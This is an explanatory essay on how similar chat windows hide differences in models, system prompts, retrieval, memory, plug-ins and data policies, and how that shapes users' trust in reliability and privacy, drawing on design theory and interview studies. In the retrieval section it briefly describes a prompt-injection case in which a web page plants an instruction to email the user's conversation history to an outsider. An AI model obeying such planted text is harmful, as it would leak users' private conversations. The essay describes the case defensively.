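# How look-alike chat interfaces affect users' judgements of AI assistants' reliability and confidentiality

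## What differs behind the same chat window

An AI assistant is a program that answers requests in ordinary language. The best known are ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in 2026. Nearly all assistants have the same kind of *chat window*, with a box to type in and a running column of messages, whether the assistant comes from a big AI company, an employer, a web browser or a two-person start-up that rents its technology from another company.

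Behind the chat window, a trained neural network called the *model* generates the text as part of a larger system. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2025) uses "model" in this sense and "assistant" for the whole deployed system, including its interface and configuration. According to the paper, tools with similar interfaces can differ widely in capability. *System configuration* here means everything behind the window that shapes an answer or affects what happens to the user's words. It varies between products, and sometimes between messages, while the window looks the same. The worry is that people who see the same window will assume the same reliability and privacy.

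### One question typed into four windows

Suppose someone has had tightness in their chest when climbing stairs for two weeks and wants to know whether to worry. They type the same question into a free personal account with a large AI provider, an account their employer pays for, an assistant in their web browser, and a custom "heart helper" that a small company has built on another firm's model and connected to an outside appointment service. All four replies appear in a similar layout. Real products like these can differ in each of the ways described below.

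The *product tier*, or the version of the service a person uses (free, paid personal, business, or the programming interface for developers), affects which models and extra functions are available and which data terms apply. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT's tool for running Python code, which OpenAI released in 2023 to paying subscribers who opted in and later made a default. A user who expected ChatGPT to run code could be right or wrong depending on the month and the subscription.

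The model that replies can also vary. On some services, a *router*, software that picks a model for an account or a single message, chooses it without telling the user. The free account might get a small, cheap model for the chest question and a stronger one for the follow-up.

Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, put the same test questions to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, both through the chat window and through the programming interface (API) to the closest matching model. Across nine sets of questions, the API answers scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the difference between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4, two successive versions. The researchers could not confirm that both routes led to an identical model, so part of the gap may come from a difference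 in models. That weakens the study as a measure of the other layers, but it makes little difference to users, who cannot see the model either. The researchers had also switched off memory and, where they could, web search, so answers could diverge more in everyday use.

Users also don't see the *system prompt* in the chat window. This is a set of instructions that the provider or a business customer gives the model before the conversation starts, and it takes priority over the user's instructions. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) gives the example of a system prompt that forbids copyrighted content, which leads the model to refuse a request for a picture of Mario and Luigi. Most providers keep the system prompt secret, and they can change it at any time. Within months, Anthropic's instructions to Claude went from permitting some sexual and violent themes in fiction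 to forbidding graphic ones.

System prompts can also have several layers. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) describes a supply chain in which the model's developer writes a base layer and the company deploying the model adds its own, and possibly no single party sees the whole prompt. The developer might require a disclaimer on every health answer. The employer might add that staff with symptoms should contact occupational health, while the owner of the heart helper might want every conversation to end in a booking. The same model could then give a referral in one window and something close to a sales pitch in another.

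*Position is Power* tested six commercial models on 50 demographic groups and found that the models described people with more bias when demographic details were in the system prompt than when they were in the user's message. Wang and colleagues added publicly circulating versions of the hidden system prompts to their API tests. The answers then varied from one try to the next about as much as those in the chat window, but the accuracy gap hardly changed, so something other than the system prompt explains most of that gap.

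*Retrieval* means fetching documents or web pages for the model to draw on. With it, the employer's assistant may answer from the company health handbook, and the browser's from whatever health forum is open on the screen. Without it, the model has only its training data, which stops at some date. Developers use retrieval to reduce invented facts, but *Lighthouse* (2026), a paper about an assistant for civil rights archives, cites earlier research that found it can make a model less safe. Retrieval can also send the user's words outside the chat, because a web search needs a query, and the query may well contain the symptom. In *Who Controls the Conversation?*, Neumann and colleagues reproduce an example in which a search for a basketball score returns a page with a planted instruction to email the user's conversation history to an outsider. A model that ranks its instructions properly ignores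 the planted one.

With *memory*, an assistant stores details from old conversations and uses them in new ones. If the person once mentioned panic attacks to the free account, the reply there may lean towards anxiety, while the employer's assistant, with no such record, may lean towards the heart. The free account's answer is better informed because the service has kept a record of what the person said.

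A *plug-in* is a connection that lets an assistant use another service, which may belong to another company. The heart helper might pass the symptom, with a name and postcode, to the appointment firm, which has its own privacy terms. The reply depends partly on what that firm sends back, and perhaps on which companies have paid for access. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical user who thinks an assistant books holidays to suit their tastes, when it is designed to favour airlines and hotels that have paid for access.

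Data policies also differ between providers, and between tiers of one provider. They set who may read a conversation, how long the company keeps it, and whether it can be used to train future models. An employer may have the right to inspect chats in an account it pays for. These terms don't affect the assistant's replies, so users can't infer them from what it writes.

*The User-In-Context Framework* (Fabes, Martin and Costanzo, 2026) groups access tiers, content rules, unannounced model changes, data practices and links to other services as forces largely invisible to the user and "authored entirely by others". That description is slightly too strong for access tiers, since people generally know whether they are paying, but it fits the rest.

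### Two judgements, and why they come apart

The person on the stairs has two things to judge. Is this answer reliable? And who can see, keep or use what I typed?

Much of the vocabulary for judging both reliability and confidentiality comes from Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review in *Human Factors* written when the machines were autopilots and plant controllers. They define trust as the attitude that an agent will help you reach your goals when you are uncertain and vulnerable. It can rest on performance (what the machine does), process (how it works) or purpose (why its designers built it). Judging an answer draws mostly on performance and process, while judging confidentiality draws on purpose and on whether a company will keep its promises.

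Gabriel and colleagues similarly distinguish competence trust, the belief that an assistant has the skills it needs, from alignment trust, the belief that the assistant or its developer has the right motives and commitments towards the user. Some philosophers object that people can rely on a machine but can't properly *trust* it, since it has no motives. Gabriel and colleagues use the word more loosely, as most people do. But the objection is useful when considering judgements of confidentiality, because a company keeps or breaks the user's confidence, even if the exchange feels like talking to the assistant.

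Reliability and confidentiality depend on different layers behind the chat window, so a user can judge one correctly and the other wrongly. Someone using the employer's account may correctly expect a good answer, from a strong model with access to the health handbook, but wrongly assume that nobody at work can read the question. Someone using the free account may be right that their boss will never see the question but wrong to think that the provider's best model wrote the reply.

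Experience corrects judgements of reliability faster than judgements of confidentiality. A visit to the doctor may expose a bad answer, whereas a company can store a conversation for years without the user noticing. Worse, people may let one judgement stand in for the other. Lee and See describe how observers reason from a system's performance to how it works, and from there to its designer's intentions. A user could move in the same way from a run of good answers to feeling that the company has their interests at heart, though good answers are no evidence about data retention.

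Whether a disclosure breaches confidence also depends on the setting. Gabriel and colleagues follow the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who defines privacy as information flowing according to the norms of its context. An employee's medical history can go to a medical team of strangers without a breach, but sharing it in front of co-workers is an invasion of privacy. The sentence about the chest is equally sensitive in all four windows, but different people may be able to read it in each.

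### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See call trust *calibrated* when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust leads people to rely on a machine when they shouldn't, while distrust leads them to ignore one that would have helped. *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025), which compares a university's chatbot with ChatGPT, extends the idea of calibration to perceptions generally, including users' perceptions of an assistant's privacy safeguards. Trust in an assistant's confidentiality is therefore calibrated when it matches what the provider promises and does.

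Calibration alone is a weak standard for trust. Suppose assistant A is right 95% of the time, assistant B is right 70% of the time, and a user trusts both at 82.5%. The user's trust matches the assistants' average accuracy, but the user cannot tell them apart. The user's trust lacks what Lee and See call *resolution*, which is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Resolution is poor when a wide range of capability maps onto a narrow range of trust. It would still be poor if the user trusted A at 84% and B at 81%, because a 25-point difference in accuracy would correspond to only a 3-point difference in trust.

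Suppose the user asks each assistant 100 questions. A makes 5 errors and B makes 30, and checking an answer always catches any error.

| What the user does | Answers checked | Errors let through |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 35 |
| Checks 100 of the 200 answers at random | 100 | 17.5 on average |
| Checks only B's answers | 100 | 5 |
| Checks everything | 200 | 0 |

The two middle rows take the same effort, and the difference between them is the benefit of resolution here. Without resolution, the user has no reason to choose B's answers for checking. If they follow a rule such as "check whatever I trust less than 80%", they check no answers, and if they raise the threshold to 90%, they check all 200.

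*Specificity* is the degree to which trust is tied to a particular part of a system. Lee and See distinguish functional specificity, which is high when trust reflects the capabilities of individual functions and modes, from temporal specificity, which is high when trust changes with those capabilities from moment to moment. A user whose trust is specific in both ways might rely on the employer's assistant when it quotes the handbook and doubt it when it interprets a symptom.

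Chat windows make it hard for users to match their trust to the system behind them. *Who Controls the Conversation?* warns that users may blame the model itself for odd behaviour caused by a system prompt. If a router chooses between A and B behind one window, the arithmetic in the table stays the same, but the user no longer has two names to attach different levels of trust to. Trust may also adjust too slowly, because a router can switch models between one message and the next, while in experiments that Lee and See review, trust changed most immediately after a fault and then continued to change over time.

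### The claim to test, and its rival

The main claim is that when assistants look alike, users lose the cues that would let them trust each one differently. They apply a judgement about one assistant to another (*trust transfer*), and they miss what designers call seams, the places where the parts of a system join or fail to match.

Older research gives decent indirect support for this. Lee and See argue that people rarely observe automation directly, so their trust depends on what the display shows and how. Trust can also depend on surface features with no obvious link to capability. In a survey they cite of more than 1,400 people, the credibility of websites depended heavily on features such as response speed, a physical address and photographs of the organisation. If surface differences affect trust that easily, identical surfaces should make it more uniform. People can still tell systems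 apart when they see which one has failed. In simulated process plants where operators could see this, a fault in one automatic controller did not lower their trust in similar controllers that worked independently.

But this is an inference from websites and simulated plants. Chat windows also have different names, logos and sometimes a work login, and the claim holds only if these cues are too weak to guide users' judgements. Cues can also mislead. Lee and See mention a finding that people thought a television set they took for a news specialist gave them better content than a general-purpose one. The name "heart helper" could similarly raise trust in an ordinary model.

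Another explanation is that people would misjudge these systems whatever they looked like. O'Brien and colleagues point to a systematic review that found over-reliance on automation across research fields, and to beginners who assumed that AI-written code was correct even after a warning that it might contain bugs. They also cite studies of spreadsheets, which look nothing like chat windows. People in those studies were much more likely to accept a wrong value as right than to reject a right one, and they grew more confident just from seeing the program produce numbers. More generally, according to *Lighthouse*, people often rely on inadequate rules of thumb when deciding how much to trust a chatbot.

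*The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that interfaces which mimic human conversation encourage people to see a model as a knowledgeable expert. This effect would come from the conversational design, not from the similarity between assistants, so it would exist even if there were only one assistant.

All of these accounts predict that people trust chatbots too much, so that finding does little to show which one is right. The accounts make different predictions about what happens when the chat windows stop looking alike. If the main claim is right, and the new differences between the windows reflect real differences behind them, trust in A should rise and trust in B should fall. If the rival account is right, people will keep trusting both at about 82.5% or higher, even when they can see the cues.

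## Arguments for showing or hiding the joins

Decades before ChatGPT, interface designers were arguing over whether different systems should look alike. Much of their vocabulary comes from *ubiquitous computing*, a 1990s research programme that planned for each person to use many small computers spread around a building instead of one on a desk. With so many devices, designers had to decide how much of the underlying technology people should notice.

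In his 1994 talk *Building Invisible Interfaces*, Mark Weiser of Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto argued that good technology is invisible. A good pencil stays out of the writer's way, and people notice it mainly when it breaks or skips. In *The World is Not a Desktop*, also from 1994, Weiser described typing text-editor commands that he had long since consciously forgotten.

Yet in the same talk Weiser called "seamless" a misleading concept. He asked whether a seamless building is one where you never notice that you have moved from place to place. He wrote that making everything the same is easy, and that the hard part is "letting everything be itself, with other things". His goal was "seamful systems, with beautiful seams".

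The two positions are compatible. Someone can walk from the kitchen to the hall without thinking about the doorway and still know which room they are in. Similarly, an assistant could be effortless to use and still make clear whether the person is in their own account or their employer's.

Weiser listed "a computer idealized as an assistant" among the ideas he thought wrong, partly because it "misplaces trust". He gave no argument for this on the slide, so it is weak support for any view of modern chatbots. His remarks on wireless networks are more useful. Connection speed changed during use for reasons users couldn't see, and Weiser asked how much of this to hide from them. An application could display the current speed, a separate control panel could report it, or users could infer it from how well things worked. A router that switches models behind one chat window raises much the same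 question. If the provider doesn't name the model, users can only infer it, and a worse answer is harder to notice than a slow connection.

### Seams that people can use

Chalmers and MacColl, in *Seamful and Seamless Design in Ubiquitous Computing* (2003), complained that companies and research funders had turned Weiser's idea of invisibility into a demand for seamless integration. Weiser, as they understood him, feared that designers would reduce every tool to a lowest common denominator. He wanted each tool to keep its own character while people moved smoothly between them. For example, a person could brush some letters in a paint program, search and replace them in a text editor, and then paint over the result.

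Their everyday example is the mobile phone. It shows signal strength as a row of bars because users can do something about a weak signal, but it hides the handover of a call from one mast to another because most users don't want or need to know about it. Some people, including one of the two authors, set their phones to show the current cell anyway, and they might use that information to find a spot where the phone switches to a stronger cell. Seams also have uses that no designer planned. Chalmers, MacColl and Bell point out in *Seamful Design* that a patchy signal gives people a credible excuse for ending a call early.

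Chalmers and MacColl's own museum system had a problem much like that of the chat window. Three people visited a Glasgow exhibition together, one walking round the room with a handheld computer, one moving through a virtual-reality model and one using a web page. A shared map showed all three as precise positions. The virtual-reality visitor's position was exact because it existed only in the software, but the position of the person in the room was an estimate from ultrasonic sensors. That estimate was within 0.52 metres of the true position half of the time and within 1.83 metres 95% of the time, and it sometimes appeared to jump by up to 2 metres. Participants sometimes struggled to work out what the others were looking at, although they cleared up some of the confusion by talking.

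The map had shown solid facts and shaky estimates in the same way, and Chalmers and MacColl concluded that they had been "excessively seamless". They suggested that a blurred area might have served better than a dot, but did not compare their map with one that showed the uncertainty.

Steve Benford, a colleague of Chalmers and MacColl, suggested four policies for displaying uncertain information. A pessimistic display shows only information known to be correct, an optimistic one shows everything as if it were correct, a cautious one marks the uncertainty, and an opportunistic one exploits it. By extension, a chat window that shows a well-sourced answer and a guess in the same type is optimistic, though Chalmers and MacColl were not writing about chatbots.

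People can also learn where the seams are through experience, without help from the display. In a game played in Sheffield in 2001, three runners with handheld computers chased online players across a map of the city. The satellite positioning was out by 12.4 metres on average, and by much more in narrow streets. The runners struggled to catch many players on the first day, but by the second they knew where the positioning worked well and waited for players to come there. But the bad spots stayed in the same places, and runners knew straight away when a catch had failed. A user whose provider can change the model overnight probably learns much less from experience.

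Chalmers and MacColl wanted people to be able to ignore a tool's mechanism in everyday use and bring it into view when they need to understand or change the tool. They also wanted the visible mechanism to be robust, simple and easy to manipulate. Chalmers and Galani took up the same condition in 2004, and it still guides designers. In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) used it as the standard for a browser tool that lets people without technical training look inside language models.

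### Seamful design comes to AI

In *Seamful XAI* (2022), Ehsan, Liao and colleagues applied these ideas to explainable AI, the field that tries to help people understand why an AI system produced a given output. Most work in the field explains what happens inside the model, for instance by listing the factors that most influenced the output. Ehsan and colleagues looked outside the model, defining a seam in AI as a mismatch between what designers assumed and the conditions in which people use the system.

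In one example, a loan officer called Nadia sees that the bank's software has rejected an application from Ahmed, one of the bank's best customers. The software lists the factors behind the decision, and nothing looks wrong. But it was last updated in 2020, when applicants could have only three active loans. The limit rose to five in 2021, and Ahmed has four. An accurate explanation of the model's reasoning could still fail to help Nadia, but if she knew the rule was outdated, she could send the application for manual review.

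This definition is wider than the older idea of a seam as a boundary between parts. A router's switch from one model to another is a boundary, and it becomes a seam in Ehsan and colleagues' sense when the provider wrongly assumes that users know they may get a weaker model.

They illustrate the benefit with a map of Wi-Fi coverage, which helps people place a desk away from the dead zones even though it doesn't improve the signal.

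The design process has three steps:

1. **Imagine breakdowns.** The team asks what could go wrong in use, such as loan officers relying on the software too much.
2. **Trace the seams.** The team asks what its own members might do to *cause* the breakdown, and looks for the answer at six stages, from data collection to later updates. It then writes each seam as a gap between expectation and reality.
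3. **Choose what to show.** A seam deserves space on the screen if it helps the user act on the AI's recommendation, gives them grounds to reject it, or lets them adapt it to their own purposes. The team can hide the others.

Ehsan and colleagues tried this out with 43 people chosen from 258 applications. Five were loan officers, and the other 38 included AI researchers, data scientists, product managers, designers and ethics specialists. Each person's video session lasted 65 minutes on average. Participants watched an introduction to seams and a worked example, then went through the three steps on the loan case at an online whiteboard. Finally, they applied the idea to their own field and discussed it in an interview.

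The participants wrote 85 seams and chose to show 47, of which 35 arose after deployment. Only one person had known anything about seamful design beforehand, but everyone wrote at least one seam and found a parallel in their own work. One described airline pricing software built on data from before Covid, and thought that travel agents who knew this would neither trust its prices blindly nor reject them completely. Participants generally said that seams would help people see what an AI system could not take into account, and so judge when to trust it.

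The participants' opinion on that last point is weak evidence. The introductory video had already told them why seams can help users, so their agreement is not surprising. Nobody made loan decisions with and without the seams on display, and the study had no comparison group. Only the five loan officers were recruited as users of such software, and a loan officer can order a manual review, which someone asking a chatbot about chest pain cannot do. Ehsan and colleagues call the findings formative. The study does show that people who build AI systems can find seams in about an hour, and that they leave out nearly half of them when told that screen space is limited.

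### Why language models might need it more

Ehsan and Riedl (2024), in *Explainable AI Reloaded*, argue that language models make this approach more important, because explaining the models' internal workings does little for ordinary users. Companies run the best-known models on their own servers and don't let outsiders inspect them. Even with access, a user would face hundreds of billions of parameters (numbers set during training). Even a good interpretation of those numbers might not help. Ehsan and Riedl ask how knowing what activates "neuron #2142" would help a schoolboy who wants to use ChatGPT for his homework.

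They also asked ChatGPT to summarise a paper they had helped write. It made up the authors' names and the place of publication, and described a framework with two dimensions as having three. One of the paper's authors almost missed the last mistake.

They suggest giving people information from around the model. A workplace tool could show which colleagues accepted or rejected its earlier suggestions, and why. Another system could break a question into smaller ones that the user can check. A system could also show the seams between its components. If it combines a model with a search engine, people could inspect what passes between the two, even if the model itself stays closed. This last suggestion bears most directly on the layers behind a chat window, since retrieval and plug-ins pass text from one component to another.

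Ehsan and Riedl describe the 43 participants of the earlier study as real-world AI users, which overstates their experience, since only five were loan officers. Their doubt about looking inside models is better supported. Before designing PatchLens, Lincroft and colleagues ran a workshop in which 13 philosophy graduate students used a technique that displays a model's provisional predictions at each stage of its processing. Nine of the ten who finished found signs of interesting behaviour in their own prompts, but they could not generalise from what they found, and one was unsure how to draw firm conclusions. A test of the finished tool on 61 non-experts was inconclusive about how much they learned. Non-experts can therefore look inside a model, but it is much less clear that they learn anything they can act on.

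### What a setting tells people

Seamful design deals mainly with how well a tool works. Helen Nissenbaum's theory of *contextual integrity*, from which Gabriel and colleagues take their definition of privacy, is a better starting point for confidentiality. It holds that each social setting has norms for the subject, sender, recipient and type of content in a flow of information, and for the terms on which the information is shared, such as "in confidence".

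People often know which norms apply because they can see where they are. A consulting room, for example, looks nothing like a pub. The chat windows in the chest-pain example look much the same, although different norms apply to them. Users therefore seem likely to fall back on the norms of a familiar setting, perhaps private messaging, which a chat window resembles. This is an inference, because Nissenbaum's theory is about which information flows are appropriate and does not predict what people will assume when their surroundings give them no clue.

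Physical settings are imperfect signals too. A consulting room, for example, doesn't show patients who else can open their electronic records. But law and professional duty require confidentiality there, so a patient who guesses from the room's appearance will usually be right. The same guess about an assistant may be right in one account and wrong in another, even though the interface looks the same.

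### What sellers have reason to supply

Hidden differences could also affect what companies offer. George Akerlof's 1970 paper "The Market for 'Lemons'" is about markets, such as the one for used cars, where sellers know more about the goods than buyers do. Suppose half the cars are good and half are lemons. Owners would sell a good car for £2,000 and a lemon for £1,000, while buyers would pay £2,400 and £1,200. If everyone could see which was which, every car could be sold to the benefit of both sides. Buyers who can't tell them apart will offer only the average, £1,800. Owners of good cars then keep them, buyers realise that only lemons are for sale, and the price drops to £1,200.

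Applying the argument about cars to assistants is again an inference. Suppose deleting conversations promptly costs a provider £1 per user each month, and users would pay £2 for it. If they can't distinguish a provider that deletes from one that only promises to, they won't pay extra to either. The provider that deletes loses £1 per user each month, and users get less privacy than they would have paid for.

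The argument is much weaker for reliability. Users catch some errors, outsiders publish test scores, and companies charge more for better models. These signals have faults. Wang and colleagues, for example, found that models scored lower in the chat window than through the programming interface. But the signals still give providers a reason to compete on reliability.

Different chat window designs alone would not solve the privacy problem, because a careless provider can quickly copy a careful one's padlock icon. Akerlof's remedies included guarantees, brand names and licensing, which work because they are expensive for a bad seller to imitate. A large business customer can negotiate a guarantee about its data and sue if the provider breaks it, but someone with a free account has to rely on the provider's reputation and the law.

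### Objections to the chat form itself

Some critics think the problem is the chat window itself, whether or not it looks like its rivals. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with a search engine, which usually lists several sources and leaves the user to compare them. A chatbot typically gives one answer and conceals the choices that went into it. Because the exchange resembles a cooperative conversation, users may not realise they can dispute the answer. Ghosh and colleagues suspect that references make this worse by implying that someone has already checked the answer. They would like more tools built for particular tasks.

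Their case relies on other people's studies, and they don't test an alternative. They also praise spreadsheets for making assumptions explicit through formulas, but this only helps users who look at the formulas, and the spreadsheet research that O'Brien and colleagues cite found people much more likely to accept a wrong value than to reject a right one.

Ghosh and colleagues cite a study in which models from different companies, asked for a metaphor about time, all gave one of the same two answers. If assistants are that similar, users who trust one assistant's answers because they trust another's may be making a smaller mistake than it seems. But similar metaphors are poor evidence of equal accuracy, and they have no bearing on whether two companies handle conversations the same way.

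*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) makes a simpler proposal, to replace the chatbot's single authoritative voice with several personas. These are meant to make users think harder and meet a wider range of views, and the paper calls for tests of whether they do. As a way of showing the joins, this could backfire. If three personas run on one model, the differences users see won't reflect any difference in the underlying system, and users may believe they have consulted three sources.

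### The case for leaving the windows alike

Similar chat interfaces have several advantages. Anyone who has learned to use one assistant can use nearly all of them, which matters most to people who find computers difficult. Shared layouts also make it easier to leave a provider whose service gets worse. They make comparison fairer too, because if someone types the same question into two similar windows, any difference in the replies comes from the systems behind them. If each assistant had its own look, surface features could influence people more, as they did in the website survey that Lee and See cite.

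Hiding complexity also saves attention. The system configuration has at least seven layers, from the model to the data policy. If the window reported on all seven with every reply, and each report took two seconds to read, someone who sends 20 messages a day would spend more than 28 hours a year reading them. People would soon stop reading and miss the one report that mattered. A warning under every answer has a similar flaw, because it doesn't show which answers to check. A participant in the *Seamful XAI* study worried about "seam bloat" for this reason. Weiser had the same doubt in 1994, when he considered colouring every on-screen button by the power it used and wrote beside the idea, "will users stand for this?"

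In some settings, consistency matters more than flexibility. Chalmers and MacColl, prominent advocates of seams, accept that encouraging people to adapt a system may be a bad choice where interaction needs to be consistent for legal, medical or educational reasons. A hospital, for example, has good reason to want its assistant to behave the same way on every ward.

All this is a strong argument for giving assistants the same controls, but a weaker one for hiding what state they are in. Cars have the brake and the accelerator in the same places and still have a fuel gauge. People can also notice some signals without having to read them. Weiser's talk included Natalie Jeremijenko's "dangling string", an eight-foot string hanging from a motor wired to the office network. It wiggled gently most of the time and spun fast when the network was busy, so people could sense the traffic without stopping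 work. A chat window could perhaps signal a change of model as quietly, though the string showed only one thing.

### Choosing which seams to show

Inman and Ribes (2019), in *Beautiful Seams*, argue that designers need not choose between seamful and seamless systems. In Lincroft and colleagues' summary, no system reveals everything, so designers must decide which boundaries to open and which to leave closed. Lincroft and colleagues add that the choice depends on what users are meant to do once they can see the mechanism. They chose to open the boundary between the finished block of text in a chat window and the model's word-by-word computation. That suits someone who wants to learn how language models work, but it would do little for the person with the tight chest.

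For someone asking a heart-health assistant about a symptom, the tests in *Seamful XAI* support showing some joins but not others. The interface should show who can read the conversation, because the replies give no hint of it and the user can act on it by choosing another account. This has to appear before they type, since afterwards the symptom is already on someone's server. A switch to a weaker model is worth showing when the question is serious, because the user could ask again or check with a doctor. The full system prompt is probably too long to help. But if the assistant's owner has told the model to steer people towards a booking, telling the user this would give them grounds to doubt the advice.

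The owner of the heart helper has little reason to reveal it and decides what the window shows. Participants in the *Seamful XAI* study expected a milder version of this conflict inside companies, between a product team's plans for selling the system and what an ethics team wanted users to see. They suggested that teams agree on their goals before choosing any seams, but this does not help when nobody in the company represents users' interests.

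## Interviews: how people picture what is behind the window

A *mental model* is a person's idea, right or wrong, of how a system works. Some people think a thermostat works like a tap, so they turn it up to 30 degrees to warm a cold room faster. The room warms at the same speed and then gets too hot. People who use AI assistants similarly act on their mental models of where the answers come from and where their words go.

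Researchers mostly learn how people picture what is behind the chat window through interviews, in which they ask people to talk while using an assistant or to draw the path their words take. If look-alike windows cause mistakes, people should apply beliefs they picked up from one assistant to another. Interviews are a good way to catch this because people often mention where they got an idea.

### Where answers come from

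In 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?*, asked 19 users to draw what happens to a message after they send it. They sorted 18 of the answers into three types. Four people saw the process as more or less magic, in which a message goes in and an answer comes out. Eight imagined a "super searcher" that picks out keywords, looks them up on the internet or in a database copied from it, and combines what it finds. Six described a "stochastic parrot", a phrase coined by critics of language models for software that strings words together by probability.

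The parrot is the most accurate picture of a language model, and only people with technical backgrounds drew it. But three of the nine people with technical backgrounds drew magic or a searcher.

The picture of the assistant as a searcher was wrong for seven of the eight people who held it. They used the free version of ChatGPT, which at that time answered from its training and did not search the web. The eighth used Bing Chat, Microsoft's assistant, which did search the web, so the picture was roughly right in that case.

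In *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), an interview study of women who asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health, participants still often assumed that the chatbot rephrased online sources or searched databases. The researchers point out that chatbots with a search tool do this.

Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, recruited 20 students at King's College London who had never used Copilot, the Microsoft assistant in the sidebar of the Edge browser. Sixteen had used ChatGPT. Seventeen were women, and the average age was 25. While thinking aloud, each participant used Copilot to find out the health benefits and drawbacks of a cooking ingredient and to plan a weekend city trip that included transport, a museum and a restaurant. The interviewers then asked about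 reliability, understanding and privacy.

The participants already had rules for writing a good request, learned by trial and error with other assistants or from friends and social media. Some of these rules were contradictory, with some participants thinking that a longer request brought a more detailed answer and others that Copilot would miss details in a long one. Nobody mentioned reading the provider's advice. When Copilot failed to find what they wanted, they often blamed their own wording.

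A user who blames the wording has no reason to suspect the system configuration. Participants also commonly believed that the same question would get the same answer later, provided the assistant's sources had not changed. Someone who believes this will not expect a provider to swap the model or rewrite the system prompt.

Most participants pictured Copilot as a search engine that summarised its results. Seymour and colleagues call this surprisingly close to the truth, since Copilot does base its answers on a Bing search. Participants may have got the idea partly from the chat window, which displayed messages such as "searching for vegetarian restaurants near Soho" while Copilot worked. They also brought a suspicion of advertising from web search. One participant wondered whether companies could pay to appear in Copilot's answers, as they can on Google. That seems a sensible question to ask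 of any assistant, and here the belief carried over from web search made the user more careful.

For matters of fact, participants trusted the links in Copilot's answers whatever website they led to, and in most cases a link was enough to stop them looking further. One participant said that a link showed the assistant was not making things up.

Another participant asked Copilot about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme and opened one of the links. The page came from an NHS trust, and its address ended in .org.uk, which the participant associated with legitimate sites. On the page, "thyme" was part of a memory aid for structuring conversations with people in distress, not the herb, but the participant noticed this only when the interviewer asked what the page was about. The participant still thought Copilot's claims were correct, because excessive bleeding or bruising sounded like a logical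 drawback, but began to wonder whether they were true.

Seymour and colleagues argue that links cannot solve the problem of invented facts, since a model can get a reference wrong in the same way it gets a sentence wrong. This is a little too pessimistic, because a reader who opens a bad reference can at least see that it is bad, though few people in this study opened the references.

Participants knew that assistants make things up, and they said they would check anything with real consequences. They usually checked with a search engine, often the one they believed Copilot was using. This would catch Copilot misreporting a page, but it would do much less to catch a mistake on the page itself, because the user would probably find the same page again.

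None of the 20 participants said anything to suggest that they regarded Microsoft differently from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, even though they used Microsoft's software at the university and had no history with OpenAI before ChatGPT. In earlier research on voice assistants, people's trust had depended on their past relationship with the company. No participant asked Copilot how it produced its answers or what would happen to their data.

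These silences are weak evidence, because someone looking up thyme has little reason to ask the assistant about its owner, and the participants were using an interviewer's laptop. The answers to direct questions are stronger evidence. When interviewers asked about privacy, most participants were unconcerned, whether or not they thought their data would stay within Microsoft. The main exception was the use of data for advertising. One participant realised only during this conversation that asking for halal restaurants would let Copilot infer their religion.

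### Which companies receive the words

People distinguished much more sharply between companies when they were asked in a different way. For *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people in the United States, aged 18 to 62, who had all used chatbots. Each participant tried to book a hotel in New York with two assistants, in random order and using wording the researchers supplied. Google's Gemini used the company's own Google Hotels service, while ChatGPT used a plug-in from the travel company Expedia. After each attempt, participants drew where they thought their information had gone.

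The researchers found four pictures, which they named after the role of the chatbot.

| Picture | Path of the user's information | Gemini | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key player | User, chatbot, parent company | 4 people | 0 |
| Medium | User, chatbot, parent company, plug-in | 4 | 0 |
| Representation | User, chatbot and parent company as one body, plug-in if any | 4 | 0 |
| Agent | User, chatbot, plug-in | 9 | 21 |

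People with the *key player* picture thought that Gemini arranged the booking itself and exchanged information with Google. Their trust in Google did not extend to Gemini. One of them thought Google had stricter rules for personal data and a more secure database. In the *medium* picture, Gemini only collects the user's information, and Google deals with the hotel service. People with this picture extended their trust in Google to Gemini.

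People with the *representation* picture saw Gemini as Google itself. This made one woman comfortable giving her card details, because she already knew the company, and made one man refuse, because of its record on privacy. In the *agent* picture, the chatbot acts on its own and passes the request straight to the booking service, with no parent company involved.

All 21 participants pictured ChatGPT as an agent, and none included OpenAI in that picture. They also worried less about ChatGPT than about Gemini. According to the paper's table, 20 of the 21 had privacy concerns about Gemini and five had concerns about ChatGPT. (Another passage in the paper gives the Gemini figure as 14 of 15, but the difference is in the same direction.) Sixteen people worried only about Gemini, and one worried only about ChatGPT. If each of those 17 had been equally likely to worry about either one, a split this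 uneven would occur about three times in 10,000.

This result seems surprising because earlier privacy research had generally found that people worry more when a second company is involved. The ChatGPT booking involved both OpenAI and Expedia, while Google ran both the chatbot and the hotel service in the other booking.

Wang, Wang and colleagues think the Expedia logo explains much of the difference between ChatGPT and Gemini. Participants noticed the logo in the ChatGPT window, knew the company, and understood that the search was going there. Gemini displayed a Google Hotels icon, but most participants overlooked it because they considered Google Hotels part of Google. With fewer clues about where their information went, they found Gemini more opaque.

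If this is right, it complicates the case for showing users where one company's system ends and another's begins. The logo marked a real boundary between two companies and gave everyone the same clear but incomplete picture. It drew attention to the company at the far end but not to the one in the middle, which received everything the user typed. The researchers say that all four pictures are incomplete or inaccurate.

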